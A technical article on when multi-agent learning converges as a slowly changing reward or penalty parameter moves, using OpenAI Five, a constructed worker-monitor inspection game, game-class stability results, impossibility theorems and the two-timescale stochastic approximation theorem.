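# Convergence and stability of multi-agent learning when reward or oversight parameters change slowly

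## The agents, the slow parameter and what it means to settle

Multi-agent learning trains several decision-making programs together, with each one's reward depending on what the others do. A familiar example is two programs that play a board game against each other; another is a program that does a job while a second program checks the work. While these agents learn, the people who run the training often change something else, such as the weight on one part of the reward, the size of a penalty or the cost of a check. They tend to change it slowly, expecting the agents to adapt as it moves. Sometimes the agents do, and the mathematics of learning in games gives conditions under which this happens. It also describes cases where the agents circle without end, jump, or land in a state that the developers cannot undo by restoring the original value.

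### How the agents learn

An agent's policy is its rule for acting. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) defines it as a function from the history of observations to a probability distribution over actions. The system it describes, OpenAI Five, played a video game between two teams of five heroes, and its policy was a neural network with about 159 million adjustable numbers. Below, x stands for the adjustable numbers of all the agents together, which in a very small problem may be just two probabilities.

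A game, in the technical sense, consists of the agents, the policies open to each, and a payoff function for each agent i. The payoff function u_i(x) gives the average reward agent i earns when everyone's policies are as in x. Most learning methods in use today improve a policy by gradient updates. The gradient v_i(x) is the direction in which a small change to agent i's own policy raises its own payoff fastest, with everyone else held still. Collect these directions into one list v, let λ be the slow parameter that the developers control, and a single round of learning is

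x ← x + α · (v(x, λ) + noise).

The step size α sets how far one update moves the policies. The noise arises because each agent has to estimate its gradient from a sample of rounds, and another sample would have given a somewhat different estimate. Even OpenAI Five, which learned from batches of one to three million time steps, relied on estimates.

The phrase "with everyone else held still" is a problem because all the agents are changing at once. Each agent updates to increase its own payoff, while the other agents' updates change how that payoff depends on its behaviour. In general, there is no single quantity that all their updates increase. So we can't expect training to settle for the usual reason, that a score keeps rising until it can't rise further.

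The natural candidate for a point where learning settles is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies x* from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. *Learning in Time-Varying Games* (Duvocelle, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2018) gives the condition as u_i(x_i*; x_−i*) ≥ u_i(x_i; x_−i*) for every agent i and every alternative x_i, where x_−i means the policies of all the other agents. If every agent still has room to move in either direction, all the gradients are zero at such a point and the average motion stops, so learning could rest there, though it will not necessarily reach it.

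### Three ways the slow parameter can move

The parameter λ has its own step size, β. "Two timescales" means that β is much smaller than α, so the agents make many updates while λ barely changes. The process that changes λ differs from case to case.

It may follow a preset schedule. The reward in OpenAI Five contained a weight called team spirit. If ρ_i is what hero i earned by its own actions and ρ̄ is the team's mean, the hero's reward was (1 − λ)ρ_i + λρ̄: at λ = 0 every hero works for itself, and at λ = 1 the five share everything equally. The goal was play at λ = 1, but Berner and colleagues found that a lower value early on gave a less noisy gradient while the heroes learned to fight individually. In a second training run, which they named Rerun, they set the weight to 0.3 and planned in advance to raise it to 0.8 from iteration 15,000, on about the thirteenth day. The rise took one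 to two days. An iteration was 32 gradient steps, so the network had tens of thousands of steps in which to adjust to a change of 0.5. (One network, copied, played all the heroes on both sides, sometimes against its own older versions. This is many players but only one learner, and theorems about separate learners do not carry over to it word for word.)

A rule may instead compute λ from what the agents are doing. In *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents*, Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) analyse travellers who learn which roads to take while an operator updates the tolls. The operator observes the traffic on each road and moves its toll a small step toward the cost that one more driver there imposes on everybody else. Here λ is the list of tolls. The analysis concerns a mathematical model of learners, not a neural-network training run.

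In the least tidy arrangement, which may well be the most common, people step in now and then to change the parameter. During OpenAI Five's ten-month main run, the team changed the training settings when improvement hit a plateau. They tested these changes on the live run because they lacked the computing power to test them separately, and they kept some and reverted others. They also introduced new game features gradually, raising the share of training games with the feature from 0% toward 100%. If the agent's skill rating fell during the increase, they went back and tried a slower one. They were careful because sudden changes could cause problems. When they gave the network full control of buying a dead hero back into play all at once, it used the action badly at first, then began adapting its whole strategy to games in which everyone misused it.

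A schedule moves λ along a known path that the agents cannot influence. When a rule adjusts λ in response to the agents' behaviour, λ and x form one system, and either can destabilise the other. Human intervention also responds to behaviour, but it happens at irregular times, changes λ in jumps, and follows no formula that could be used in a proof.

### A small inspection game

Two agents are enough to show most of what can happen. A worker can break a rule or comply, and a monitor can check or not. Such problems are called inspection games. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to the arms-control studies of the 1960s and surveys its later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance. The version below is a constructed example, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic.

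| | Monitor checks | Monitor does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Worker violates | worker −λ, monitor −0.2 | worker 1, monitor −1 |
| Worker complies | worker 0, monitor −0.2 | worker 0, monitor 0 |

The worker violates with probability p and the monitor checks with probability q, so x is the pair (p, q). A check always catches a violation, and every check lowers the monitor's payoff by c = 0.2. The penalty λ is the slow parameter.

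No pair of fixed habits is stable here. If the monitor always checks, the worker complies; then checking is a waste and the monitor stops; then violating pays; then checking pays again. The only equilibrium is one in which both randomise, and each will randomise only if its two options are equally good. For the worker, violating earns (1 − q) · 1 − q · λ = 1 − (1 + λ)q on average, against 0 for complying. These are equal when

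q* = 1/(1 + λ).

For the monitor, checking costs c whatever happens, and not checking costs p on average. These are equal when

p* = c = 0.2.

The penalty λ does not appear in the second result because the violation rate must leave the monitor indifferent, and the monitor's payoffs do not depend on λ.

| At equilibrium | λ = 1 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Checking rate q* | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Violation rate p* | 0.2 | 0.2 |
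| Undetected violations per round, p*(1 − q*) | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Monitor's average cost per round | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A developer who quadruples the penalty gets the same number of violations and less checking, and more of the violations go unseen.

Tsebelis (1989) proved this effect in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* for a general game between the police and drivers who may speed. Putting the payoffs above into his formulas gives exactly these values of p* and q*. He called the belief that a larger fine must reduce speeding the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, because it treats the police as a fixed probability, like the weather, rather than as an opponent who reacts. He also showed that paying people to comply fails in the same way. Lowering violations at equilibrium requires changing the monitor's payoffs. In the constructed game, halving the cost of a check halves the violation rate.

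Tsebelis allowed that a higher penalty plausibly does reduce violations in the short run, and with gradient updates we can calculate how long the reduction lasts. The worker's gradient is 1 − (1 + λ)q and the monitor's is p − c. If the agents start at the equilibrium for λ = 1 and λ jumps to 4, with α = 0.01 and no noise, the worker's gradient drops at once from 0 to −1.5 and violations reach zero in about 14 updates. With no violations to find, the monitor lowers its checking rate by 0.002 per update. Violating starts to pay again only when that rate falls below 0.2, roughly 140 updates later, so anyone who evaluated the new penalty during that period would have reported a complete success.

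How far the result can be trusted outside this table depends first on who collects the penalty. In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) analyses ticket control on Munich's public transport, where the inspecting side keeps the fines. The equilibrium rate of fare-dodging there is the cost of an inspection divided by the fine, so a higher fine reduces it. If the monitor receives the penalty λ in the constructed game, p* becomes c/(1 + λ), which is 0.1 at λ = 1 and 0.04 at λ = 4. The first thing to check is therefore whether a penalty term in the worker's reward also appears in the monitor's reward.

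In *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990), Bianco objected to the original argument's single-round game and argued for an iterated one. The objection has some force for trained agents, which meet many thousands of times. If their policies can depend on earlier rounds, threats and reputations become possible, and p* = c need not be the only outcome. Here each policy is a single probability, so repetition only gives the agents more practice. It also matters that the monitor cannot commit to a strategy. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus and Zamir, 1995) treats the case of an inspector who announces a checking strategy and is bound by it as a separate problem, called leadership.

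Chance can also break the result. In *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) simulated 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors who copy more successful peers. Penalties that were very high or barely above the gain from the crime nearly always eliminated crime, while those in between did worst. Behaviour oscillates, and at some penalties crime falls so close to zero that a little randomness removes the last offender, leaving nobody to copy. The population then settles at a point that is not a Nash equilibrium, since a citizen who tried a crime might profit once inspectors stop looking. Neural policies do not learn by copying, but something loosely similar can happen to them. Berner and colleagues occasionally saw their agent learn very early never to use a new action, so it never found out where the action helped.

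### Four meanings of "settle"

People who say that training has settled may be claiming any of the following, and the claims differ in strength.

1. The current policies converge. The distance between x and one fixed point shrinks to zero as training goes on.
2. The current policies stay near a point. After some update, the distance never again exceeds a small bound. With noise and a constant step size this is usually the best one can hope for, because every update adds a fresh error in proportion to α. A smaller α gives a tighter bound and slower learning.
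3. Only the time average converges. The mean of x over all updates so far approaches a point, while x itself may do anything.
4. The policies stay within a set, for example a closed loop that they travel round indefinitely. The claim is worth only as much as the set is small; p and q stay between 0 and 1 whatever happens.

The third is the misleading one, as the inspection game shows. Suppose that p and q go round a closed loop, as they do under several simple learning rules. The monitor's checking rate rises when p is above 0.2 and falls when p is below it, at a speed proportional to the gap. After one full loop the checking rate is back where it began, so its rises and falls have cancelled, and p must have averaged exactly 0.2 over the loop, however wide the loop is.

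Ishikawa and Fontanari give the same argument for their model without the chance effects, where behaviour does run in closed loops. With a gain from crime of 4, a reward of 4 for a catch and a checking cost of 1, the average share of offenders over a cycle is 0.25 whatever the penalty. But if the two populations start at one half each and the penalty is very high, the share of offenders comes close to 1 at the peak of the cycle. A chart of the running average would level off at 0.25, as if training had finished. But developers deploy the policy from one particular moment, when nearly everybody could be offending.

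Agents can do well on average without behaving sensibly. Many learning rules guarantee low regret, meaning that in the long run an agent does no worse than if it had always played the best single action. Duvocelle and colleagues point out that in games with finitely many actions, this guarantee constrains only the long-run frequencies of joint play, and the frequencies it allows can include play made up entirely of dominated strategies, which are strategies that some alternative beats whatever the others do. They also cite two-player games in which low-regret learners cycle for ever at a fixed distance from every equilibrium.

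All four meanings assume a fixed target. When λ changes, the target changes too, so we use the equilibrium map h(λ), which gives the equilibrium the agents would reach if the parameter stayed at λ. For the inspection game, h(λ) = (0.2, 1/(1 + λ)). The distance between the current policies and h(λ) is the tracking error. Duvocelle and colleagues distinguish two cases. If the game eventually stops changing, one can ask for convergence in the first sense. If it never stops, there is no fixed target to converge to, so they ask whether the tracking error, averaged over time, goes to zero. This is a much stricter demand than the third meaning because distances cannot cancel. If two agents' policies circle the equilibrium in a wide loop, their average position is at the equilibrium, but their average distance from it is well above zero. The tracking error also changes as soon as λ does, before any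 agent has reacted. When the developers raise the penalty from 1 to 4 in one step, the tracking error immediately rises from 0 to 0.3, although neither policy has changed.

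## Which games let agents settle when the parameter is held fixed

Changing λ slowly gives the agents more updates at each value, which helps only if those updates bring them closer to the equilibrium h(λ). If the agents would cycle forever with λ fixed, a slower schedule only adds more cycles, and if they would drift away from the equilibrium, it lets them drift further. So before asking how slowly λ must change, we need to know what the agents do when it is fixed, which depends on the game and the update rule.

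### Local stability and the inspection game

Near an equilibrium x*, the gradients v change almost in proportion to the displacement z = x − x*. Let J be the matrix of those proportions, so that each entry gives the change in one gradient per unit change in one policy number. Without noise, a round of learning is then

z ← z + αJz.

The eigenvalues of J describe this motion. An eigenvalue a + bi corresponds to a component that grows at rate a (or decays, if a is negative) while rotating at speed b. One update multiplies the size of that component by √((1 + αa)² + α²b²). For very small steps, the equilibrium is stable if a is negative for every eigenvalue. For larger steps, α must also be smaller than −2a/(a² + b²) for every eigenvalue, so faster rotation requires smaller steps. This test applies only to small displacements from the equilibrium, so it does not show what happens to agents that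 start far away.

In the inspection game, the worker's gradient is 1 − (1 + λ)q and the monitor's is p − 0.2. Neither depends on the agent's own probability, so the Jacobian J has zeros on its diagonal. Its rows are (0, −(1 + λ)) and (1, 0), and its eigenvalues are ±i√(1 + λ). Because a is zero, the agents' probabilities rotate around the equilibrium without converging to it.

With infinitely small steps, the quantity

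H = (p − p*)² + (1 + λ)(q − q*)²

never changes, and play goes round an ellipse. Finite steps are worse. If both agents update simultaneously, each update multiplies H by 1 + α²(1 + λ), so play spirals outward. With α = 0.01 and λ = 1, a loop takes about 440 updates and is about 4.5% wider than the one before. An error of 0.01 in the violation rate grows to 0.2 in roughly 30,000 updates. At that size the violation rate hits zero on every loop, which stops the growth, and from then on it swings between 0 and slightly more than 0.4. A developer who spreads a change in the penalty over 100,000 updates instead of 1,000, hoping to be careful, gives the spiral time to reach its full width.

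### Strongly monotone games: a distance that shrinks

The most comfortable case is a strongly monotone game. Its gradients satisfy, for some fixed μ > 0 and every two policy profiles x and y,

(v(x) − v(y)) · (x − y) ≤ −μ‖x − y‖².

The inequality means that if two copies of the training run start from different policies, the gradients pull the copies together at a rate of at least μ. If it holds only with μ = 0, the game is monotone but not strongly monotone, and the copies don't move apart, but they may not get closer. Dong, Wang and Yu (2024), in *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Monotone Games under Bandit Feedback*, trace the class to Rosen (1965). In one of their examples of a monotone game, firms compete by choosing how much to produce, and the price falls by b for each extra unit on the market. Raising a firm's output by one unit lowers its own gradient by 2b and every other firm's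 by b, which makes the game strongly monotone with μ = b.

The squared distance to the equilibrium, ‖x − x*‖², is a Lyapunov function. Setting y = x* in the inequality shows that, in continuous time, it falls at a rate of at least 2μ times its current value. If the gradients at any two profiles also differ by at most L times the distance between the profiles, then each noiseless update with step size α multiplies the squared distance by at most 1 − 2αμ + α²L², which is below 1 whenever α < 2μ/L². The current policies therefore converge from any starting point under plain simultaneous gradient updates, without averaging.

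Noise and poor feedback slow convergence considerably. Dong and colleagues collect the known rates for T rounds of play. In strongly monotone games, the error shrinks geometrically with exact gradients and as 1/T with noisy ones. If each agent sees only the payoff it received (bandit feedback), the best rate they list is 1/√T, so halving the error takes four times as many rounds. For games that are merely monotone, they prove a rate of T^(−1/4) under bandit feedback, so halving the error takes sixteen times as many rounds. When payoffs are linear in each agent's own policy, as in the inspection game, their rate drops to T^(−1/6), and halving the error takes sixty-four times as many rounds.

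The inspection game is not monotone as it stands. For two profiles that differ by dp and dq, the left side of the inequality is −λ·dp·dq, which can have either sign. But if we give the monitor's coordinate a weight of 1 + λ when measuring distance, which gives the squared distance H above, the left side is exactly zero for every pair of profiles. The game is therefore a borderline case, in which nothing pulls the copies together or pushes them apart.

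### Potential games: a score that rises

Potential games, unlike most games, have a common score Φ(x). Whenever one agent alone changes its policy, its payoff changes by exactly as much as Φ does. The joint gradient v is then the gradient of Φ, and with small enough steps every noiseless update raises Φ. The gap between Φ and its upper limit serves as the Lyapunov function. The matrix J is symmetric, so its eigenvalues are real and there is no rotation. Under mild conditions, the current policies themselves converge.

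Agents may not converge to a good outcome. A potential game can have many equilibria of very different quality, and which one the agents reach depends on where they start. Neural-network policies can also stop at a point where no small change would improve them but a large one would.

Giving all agents the same reward is the simplest way to get a potential function. With the team-spirit weight at 1, all five heroes on an OpenAI Five team earned the team's mean reward, and against a frozen opponent that mean is Φ. At a weight of 0.3, each hero's individual reward also counts, so a common Φ may not exist. If the opposing team is learning too, a common Φ is no longer guaranteed even at a weight of 1.

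A randomly chosen game is almost never a potential game. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026) considers n-player games that have at least one pure equilibrium, where no agent randomises, and in which no agent is ever indifferent between two of its actions. It shows that best responses never form a cycle in at most a fraction e^(−cn2^n) of these games, for some constant c > 0. Potential games make up only part of that fraction.

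They also found that when there are many players relative to the number of actions each can take, all but an exponentially small share of these games have a useful property: best responses can lead from any non-equilibrium combination of actions to every pure equilibrium. If each agent in such a game repeats its previous action with some probability in each period and otherwise switches to its best response, play reaches a pure equilibrium with certainty and stays there.

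This is weaker evidence that a training run will settle than it looks, because the count treats every game of a given size as equally likely, and developers do not choose reward functions at random. Johnston and colleagues do not address how long convergence takes, and the share of well-behaved games stays below one when there are few players and many actions. The inspection game has no pure equilibrium, so the result does not apply to it.

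### Two-player zero-sum games: averages that converge

In a two-player zero-sum game, one agent's gain is the other's loss. The inspection game can be converted into a zero-sum game without changing which action is better for either agent. The two payoffs sum to zero once we multiply the monitor's payoffs by 1 + λ and add to each agent's payoff a suitable amount that depends only on the other agent's action.

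The oldest learning rule for such games is fictitious play, which Brown introduced around 1950. In each round, every player chooses a best response to the frequencies of the opponent's past actions. Robinson proved that in any zero-sum game these frequencies converge to the set of Nash equilibria, but the players' current policies need not converge. In the inspection game, a worker that follows the rule always violates when the monitor has so far checked less often than q*, and always complies when the monitor has checked more often. Its probability of violating keeps jumping between 0 and 1 throughout training.

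Even the averages can fail to converge. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, considers games with a whole range of equilibria. In one example, the row player has two actions, and the column player can always hold the row player's payoff to 1/4. Any mix that gives the row player's first action a probability between 1/4 and 3/4 is optimal. In a simulation of 10,000 rounds, the frequency of that action kept wandering across this range. Moon proves that, for a class of such games, the frequencies do not converge to a single point under any tie-breaking rule. The row player loses nothing by this, but h(λ) is not a single point in such a game, and the tracking error to a chosen equilibrium need not shrink.

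Convergence can also be slow. Daskalakis and Pan's *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* shows that when each player has n actions, the error in fictitious play can shrink as slowly as t^(−1/n) over t rounds, at least under some tie-breaking rules. With ten actions per player, halving the error could take about a thousand times as many rounds.

Gradient-type rules with low regret have the same limitation. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) reviews results in which the time average converges while play diverges, repeats periodically or is formally chaotic. It also lists rules whose current policies do converge in zero-sum games, including the extra-gradient method. In this method, each agent takes a trial step, computes its gradient at the joint point reached by both trial steps, and applies that gradient from its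 original position. In the inspection game, each round multiplies H by 1 − α²(1 + λ) + α⁴(1 + λ)². This factor is below 1 for small α, so play spirals inward and converges to the exact equilibrium.

Noisy gradients keep the agents from settling at equilibrium. Each round, H shrinks by an amount proportional to α², but the noise adds error to H that is also proportional to α². A smaller step size reduces both by the same factor, so the agents still hover at about the same distance from equilibrium.

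### Regularisation as a cure for circling

The more common remedy is to change the game slightly. Subtract (τ/2)(p − 1/2)² from the worker's payoff and (τ/2)(q − 1/2)² from the monitor's, so that each policy feels a pull toward a coin flip. The new gradients are

worker: 1 − (1 + λ)q − τ(p − 1/2)

monitor: p − 0.2 − τ(q − 1/2).

Each gradient now falls as the agent's own probability rises, which puts −τ in both diagonal entries of J. The eigenvalues become −τ ± i√(1 + λ), so the circling decays, and H, measured from the new equilibrium, is a proper Lyapunov function. The game is strongly monotone in that weighted distance, with μ = τ. Simultaneous updates converge as long as α < 2τ/(τ² + 1 + λ), and this bound decreases as λ grows.

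The table compares the rules in the constructed game at λ = 4 and α = 0.01, without noise and near the resting point. "Taking turns" means the monitor reacts to the worker's new violation rate instead of the old one.

| Update rule | Resting point (p, q) | Distance from it |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous gradients | (0.2, 0.2) | doubles every 2,800 updates |
| Gradients, taking turns | (0.2, 0.2) | stays on a closed loop |
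| Extra-gradient | (0.2, 0.2) | halves every 2,800 updates |
| Simultaneous, τ = 0.1 | (0.171, 0.207) | halves every 920 updates |
| Simultaneous, τ = 0.01 | (0.197, 0.201) | doubles every 4,600 updates |

With τ = 0.1 the agents settle quickly, but at the equilibrium of the altered game, shown in the middle column. At λ = 1 this is about (0.201, 0.515), very close to the original game's (0.2, 0.5). At λ = 4 the violation rate is 0.171 instead of 0.2, so a developer who raised the penalty from 1 to 4 would see violations fall by about 15%. In the original game, the penalty has no effect on violations at equilibrium.

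The regulariser causes the fall in the violation rate. At λ = 4 the monitor would check only a fifth of the time, and the regulariser's pull toward one half acts like a small reward for checking. This reward is τ(1/2 − q), about 0.029 per check, and it reduces the monitor's net loss per check from 0.2 to 0.171. The violation rate follows that loss, as it always does in this game. If the developers later remove the regulariser to clean up the policies, the resting point moves back to 0.2 and the circling returns.

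A smaller τ reduces the bias but requires a smaller step size. In the last row of the table, τ is reduced but α stays at 0.01, which is now above the ceiling, so play spirals outward again. Even with the best step size for each τ, halving the distance takes about 690 updates at τ = 0.1 and about 69,000 at τ = 0.01, so dividing the bias by ten takes a hundred times as many updates.

Some methods avoid a fixed bias by moving the reference point. Dong and colleagues penalise distance from the agent's latest policy, so the penalty vanishes once the policy stops changing. They prove that their update converges to an equilibrium of the original game.

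### General games

Outside these classes, even the averages can fail to converge. Shapley published the standard example for fictitious play in 1964. Two players each have three actions, numbered 1 to 3. The row player earns 1 by matching the column player's action and 0 otherwise. The column player earns 1 by choosing the action just before the row player's, where 3 comes before 1. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each action a third of the time.

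Under fictitious play, the pair instead cycles through six combinations of actions in a fixed order, staying at each one for a run of rounds. In the long term, each run is about 1.47 times as long as the one before, and so about ten times as long as the same combination's previous run. New runs are therefore always long enough to shift the historical frequencies, and each action's share keeps swinging between about 13% and 59%, however many rounds are averaged.

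Shapley's result concerns one learning rule, but *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proves a result about a large class of them. A rule is uncoupled if each player's movement depends on the current policies and that player's own payoff function, but not on the payoff functions of others. Nearly all multi-agent training is uncoupled, since each agent learns from its own reward. Hart and Mas-Colell require the rule to be smooth, to converge to equilibrium from every starting point, and to have only eigenvalues with negative real parts there. They prove that no uncoupled rule meets these conditions in every game of certain families, even though each game has exactly one equilibrium.

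Their three-player version has a short proof. Each player has two actions and gains by choosing differently from the next player in a circle. In the central game, everyone plays each action with probability one half at equilibrium. Now move player 1 to a nearby probability y and leave players 2 and 3 at one half. This is the equilibrium of a neighbouring game in which only player 3's payoffs differ, so a convergent rule must leave player 1 at rest there. Player 1's rule cannot depend on player 3's payoffs, so it must also leave player 1 at rest in the central game, for every such y. Player 1's policy therefore has no effect on its own movement, and its diagonal entry of J is zero. The same argument shows that the other two diagonal entries are zero. The eigenvalues of a matrix have the same sum as its diagonal entries, so the eigenvalues of J sum to zero and cannot all have negative real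 parts.

The argument also applies to the inspection game. Changing the checking cost c moves p* without changing the worker's payoffs, and changing λ moves q* without changing the monitor's. Any smooth uncoupled rule that rests at the right equilibrium for every c and λ must therefore have zeros on the diagonal of J, as plain gradient updates do. A smooth uncoupled rule that damps the circling must then rest at the wrong point for some values of c or λ, so the bias in the table is not specific to one regulariser. The extra-gradient method avoids this because the worker's second gradient depends on the monitor's trial step, and through that step on the monitor's payoffs.

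Memory helps agents settle, but no single rule that uses it works in every game. *Higher-order* rules let each agent carry extra internal variables besides its policy, such as a running record of its payoffs. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2023) proves that for any game with an isolated equilibrium in which every action has positive probability, some higher-order gradient rule converges to that equilibrium from nearby, and the same rule still works if the payoffs change a little. It also proves that every such rule fails in some game with a unique equilibrium of this kind. Even similar games can require different rules. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) gives two four-player games with identical payoff matrices and the same mixed equilibrium, where an anticipatory learning rule can reach the equilibrium in one game but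 not in the other.

Hart and Mas-Colell later showed, in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, that players who experiment at random and remember the last two periods can find a pure equilibrium with certainty whenever one exists. But *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) proves that in games with n players and two actions each, any uncoupled rule needs a number of rounds exponential in n to guarantee even an approximate equilibrium.

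### What the impossibility theorem proves

Milionis and colleagues dropped the uncoupled condition and asked whether any rule, even one with full knowledge of everyone's payoffs, could converge to Nash equilibrium in all games. Their impossibility theorem covers rules that are continuous, deterministic and memoryless, so that the current policies determine the next move. The common summary, "no learning rule converges to Nash equilibrium in all games", is therefore broader than the theorem.

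The theorem concerns a variant of rock-paper-scissors with two players and three actions each. The game is degenerate, meaning that its payoffs contain exact ties and almost any small change to them would remove its unusual structure. Its equilibria form a closed six-sided loop in the four-dimensional space of policies, rather than isolated points.

The notion of convergence is also strong. A point is chain recurrent if play that starts there can return to it with the help of arbitrarily small nudges along the way. By the theorem, no rule for this game has a chain recurrent set exactly equal to the set of equilibria. If the loop of equilibria attracted play from everywhere in this sense, its topological index would have to equal that of the whole policy space. The indices differ because the loop has a hole and the policy space doesn't, so some starting points must stay away from the loop.

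For non-degenerate games, the same paper proves the opposite. In its construction, play moves straight toward one chosen equilibrium, slowing to a stop at any equilibrium on the way. This satisfies even the paper's strong definition, but it is useless as a learning rule because someone has to find the equilibrium before learning starts.

The result also extends to approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than ε by switching. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it holds for ε up to about 0.09. This version covers a set of games with positive measure, so exact ties are no longer necessary. It is less damaging than that coverage suggests, because it keeps the strong definition, which requires the chain recurrent points to be all the approximate equilibria and nothing else. In most of the games it covers, the straight-line rule still reaches an exact equilibrium.

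### Why convergent rules may be too hard to compute

*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) makes these limits explicit by separating several definitions of convergence. The simplest requires every path to end at some equilibrium. A stricter one also requires a Lyapunov function that falls along every path until play reaches an equilibrium. Straight-line rules satisfy both in every game, including degenerate ones. The impossibility theorem depends on a further requirement that the Lyapunov function take the same value on all equilibria that are connected to each other, so that the whole loop of equilibria counts as one endpoint.

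Convergent rules exist, but Biggar and colleagues argue that the real obstacle is computing them. They call a rule locally tractable if its next step from any given policies can be computed in time polynomial in the size of the game, even if the number of steps is extremely large. They construct two families of convergent rules for non-degenerate games and show that both are almost certainly not locally tractable.

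The first family is the straight-line rule. If its direction were easy to compute, one could compute it at a single point, draw the line, and search the line for an equilibrium. Searching a line is provably easy, so this would give a fast way to find equilibria in general. That would imply P = PPAD, which few researchers believe. The second family cuts the policy space into slabs with an equilibrium in each, steers play toward the local equilibrium, and blends the directions near the borders. Computing its directions quickly would reveal whether a game has more than one equilibrium. That problem is NP-hard, and a fast solution would imply NP = RP, which most researchers think is false.

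One result extends beyond the two families. If any convergent rule were locally tractable and had a Lyapunov function that was easy to evaluate, the complexity classes PPAD and CLS would be the same, and researchers believe they are different. Developers are therefore unlikely to find a general-purpose training rule with an easily computed progress measure that certifies it is working in every game.

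The general claim that P = PPAD if some locally tractable rule converges in every game remains a conjecture. The paper describes it as very plausible, mainly because decades of searching have produced no such rule. But it shows that the usual kind of proof, which treats the rule as a black box and queries it at a modest number of points, cannot establish the conjecture unless P = PPAD. The conjecture is about rules that work in all games, so it does not affect the guarantees for monotone, potential or zero-sum games.

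Biggar and colleagues conclude that the Nash equilibrium is the wrong thing to predict. They propose assuming a standard learning rule, the replicator dynamic, and describing a game by the sets where that rule ends up and how often it ends up in each. Under this approach, if agents circle at every fixed λ, one would follow a moving loop as λ changes, and h(λ) would only be a point inside it.

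## The two-timescale convergence theorem

Suppose the agents would reach h(λ) if the developers left λ alone, as they do in a strongly monotone game. The basic result about what happens when λ moves comes from stochastic approximation, the study of procedures that make repeated small updates from noisy measurements. It describes the agents and the parameter by two coupled recursions:

x_{n+1} = x_n + α_n · (v(x_n, λ_n) + noise)

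λ_{n+1} = λ_n + β_n · (g(x_n, λ_n) + noise).

The first is the familiar learning rule, with a step size that may now change from one update n to the next. In the second, g is the average direction in which the developers' rule moves the parameter. This direction may depend on the agents' policies, as a toll depends on traffic, or on λ alone.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem goes back to Borkar's *Stochastic approximation with two time scales* (1997). A 2024 paper by Borkar with the same title restates it with the following assumptions.

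1. **Smooth updates.** For some constant L, ‖v(x, λ) − v(x′, λ′)‖ ≤ L(‖x − x′‖ + ‖λ − λ′‖), and the same holds for g. Functions with this property are called Lipschitz.
2. **Step sizes.** Σα_n = Σβ_n = ∞, while Σ(α_n² + β_n²) < ∞.
3. **Separation.** β_n/α_n → 0.
4. **Noise that averages out.** Given everything that has happened so far, the noise in each recursion has mean zero, and its expected squared size is at most K(1 + ‖x_n‖² + ‖λ_n‖²) for some constant K.
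5. **Bounded iterates.** sup_n(‖x_n‖ + ‖λ_n‖) < ∞ with probability one.
6. **Agents that settle.** For every frozen λ, the equation dx/dt = v(x, λ) has a single equilibrium h(λ), which attracts play from every starting point, and h is Lipschitz.
7. **A parameter that settles.** The equation dλ/dt = g(h(λ), λ) has a single equilibrium λ*, which attracts from everywhere.

Then, with probability one, λ_n converges to λ* and x_n converges to h(λ*). The conclusion concerns the current policies, not their averages.

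The step sizes α_n = n^(−0.6) and β_n = 1/n satisfy assumptions 2 and 3. The agents' step size is about 6 times the parameter's at update 100 and about 250 times at update one million.

Whether Assumption 6 holds depends on the class of game. A strongly monotone game with interior equilibria satisfies it. If changing λ by one unit changes the gradients by at most M, then h(λ) moves by at most M/μ, so a larger μ, which means a stronger pull toward equilibrium, also makes the equilibrium less sensitive to λ. A potential game with several equilibria does not satisfy the assumption. Neither does the plain inspection game, because its agents circle the equilibrium, but the version with regularisation weight τ = 0.1 does for penalties between 1 and 4. The equilibrium moves smoothly over that range. Raising the penalty by 0.1 lowers the equilibrium checking rate by about 0.026 near λ = 1 and by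 about 0.004 near λ = 4.

### Why it holds

The proof measures time on two scales, fast and slow. Each update advances fast time by α_n and slow time by β_n. Both times go to infinity because the sums of α_n and β_n diverge.

*The agents face an almost constant λ.* With the step sizes above, a stretch of training that starts at update one million and lasts 10 units on the fast clock contains about 40,000 updates. Over that stretch, λ moves by at most about 0.04 times the largest value of g. For a 10-unit stretch starting at update one billion, the bound falls to about 0.0025 times that value. The variance of the noise accumulated over a stretch also tends to zero, because it is roughly 10α_n times the variance of a single measurement.

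*They approach h(λ).* The policies therefore follow dx/dt = v(x, λ), with λ frozen, more and more closely over successive stretches. By assumption 6, solutions of that equation converge to h(λ). Because the policies stay in a bounded region, for any chosen distance there is a stretch length that brings them within that distance of h(λ) from every starting point in the region. Repeating the argument for smaller and smaller distances shows that the tracking error ‖x_n − h(λ_n)‖ tends to 0. Doan's *Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (2020) points out that stability at each frozen λ does not immediately imply that x follows a moving equilibrium. The argument also needs the movement of λ to become negligible on the fast clock.

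*On the slow timescale, the agents have already settled.* One unit of slow time starting at update one million lasts about 1.7 million updates, or 309 units of fast time. In the regularised inspection game, the agents' error halves about every 7 units of fast time, so it halves more than forty times in that period. The parameter's average motion is then g(h(λ), λ) plus a vanishing error.

*The two limits combine.* By assumption 7, λ_n converges to λ*. Since h is continuous, h(λ_n) converges to h(λ*), and x_n converges with it.

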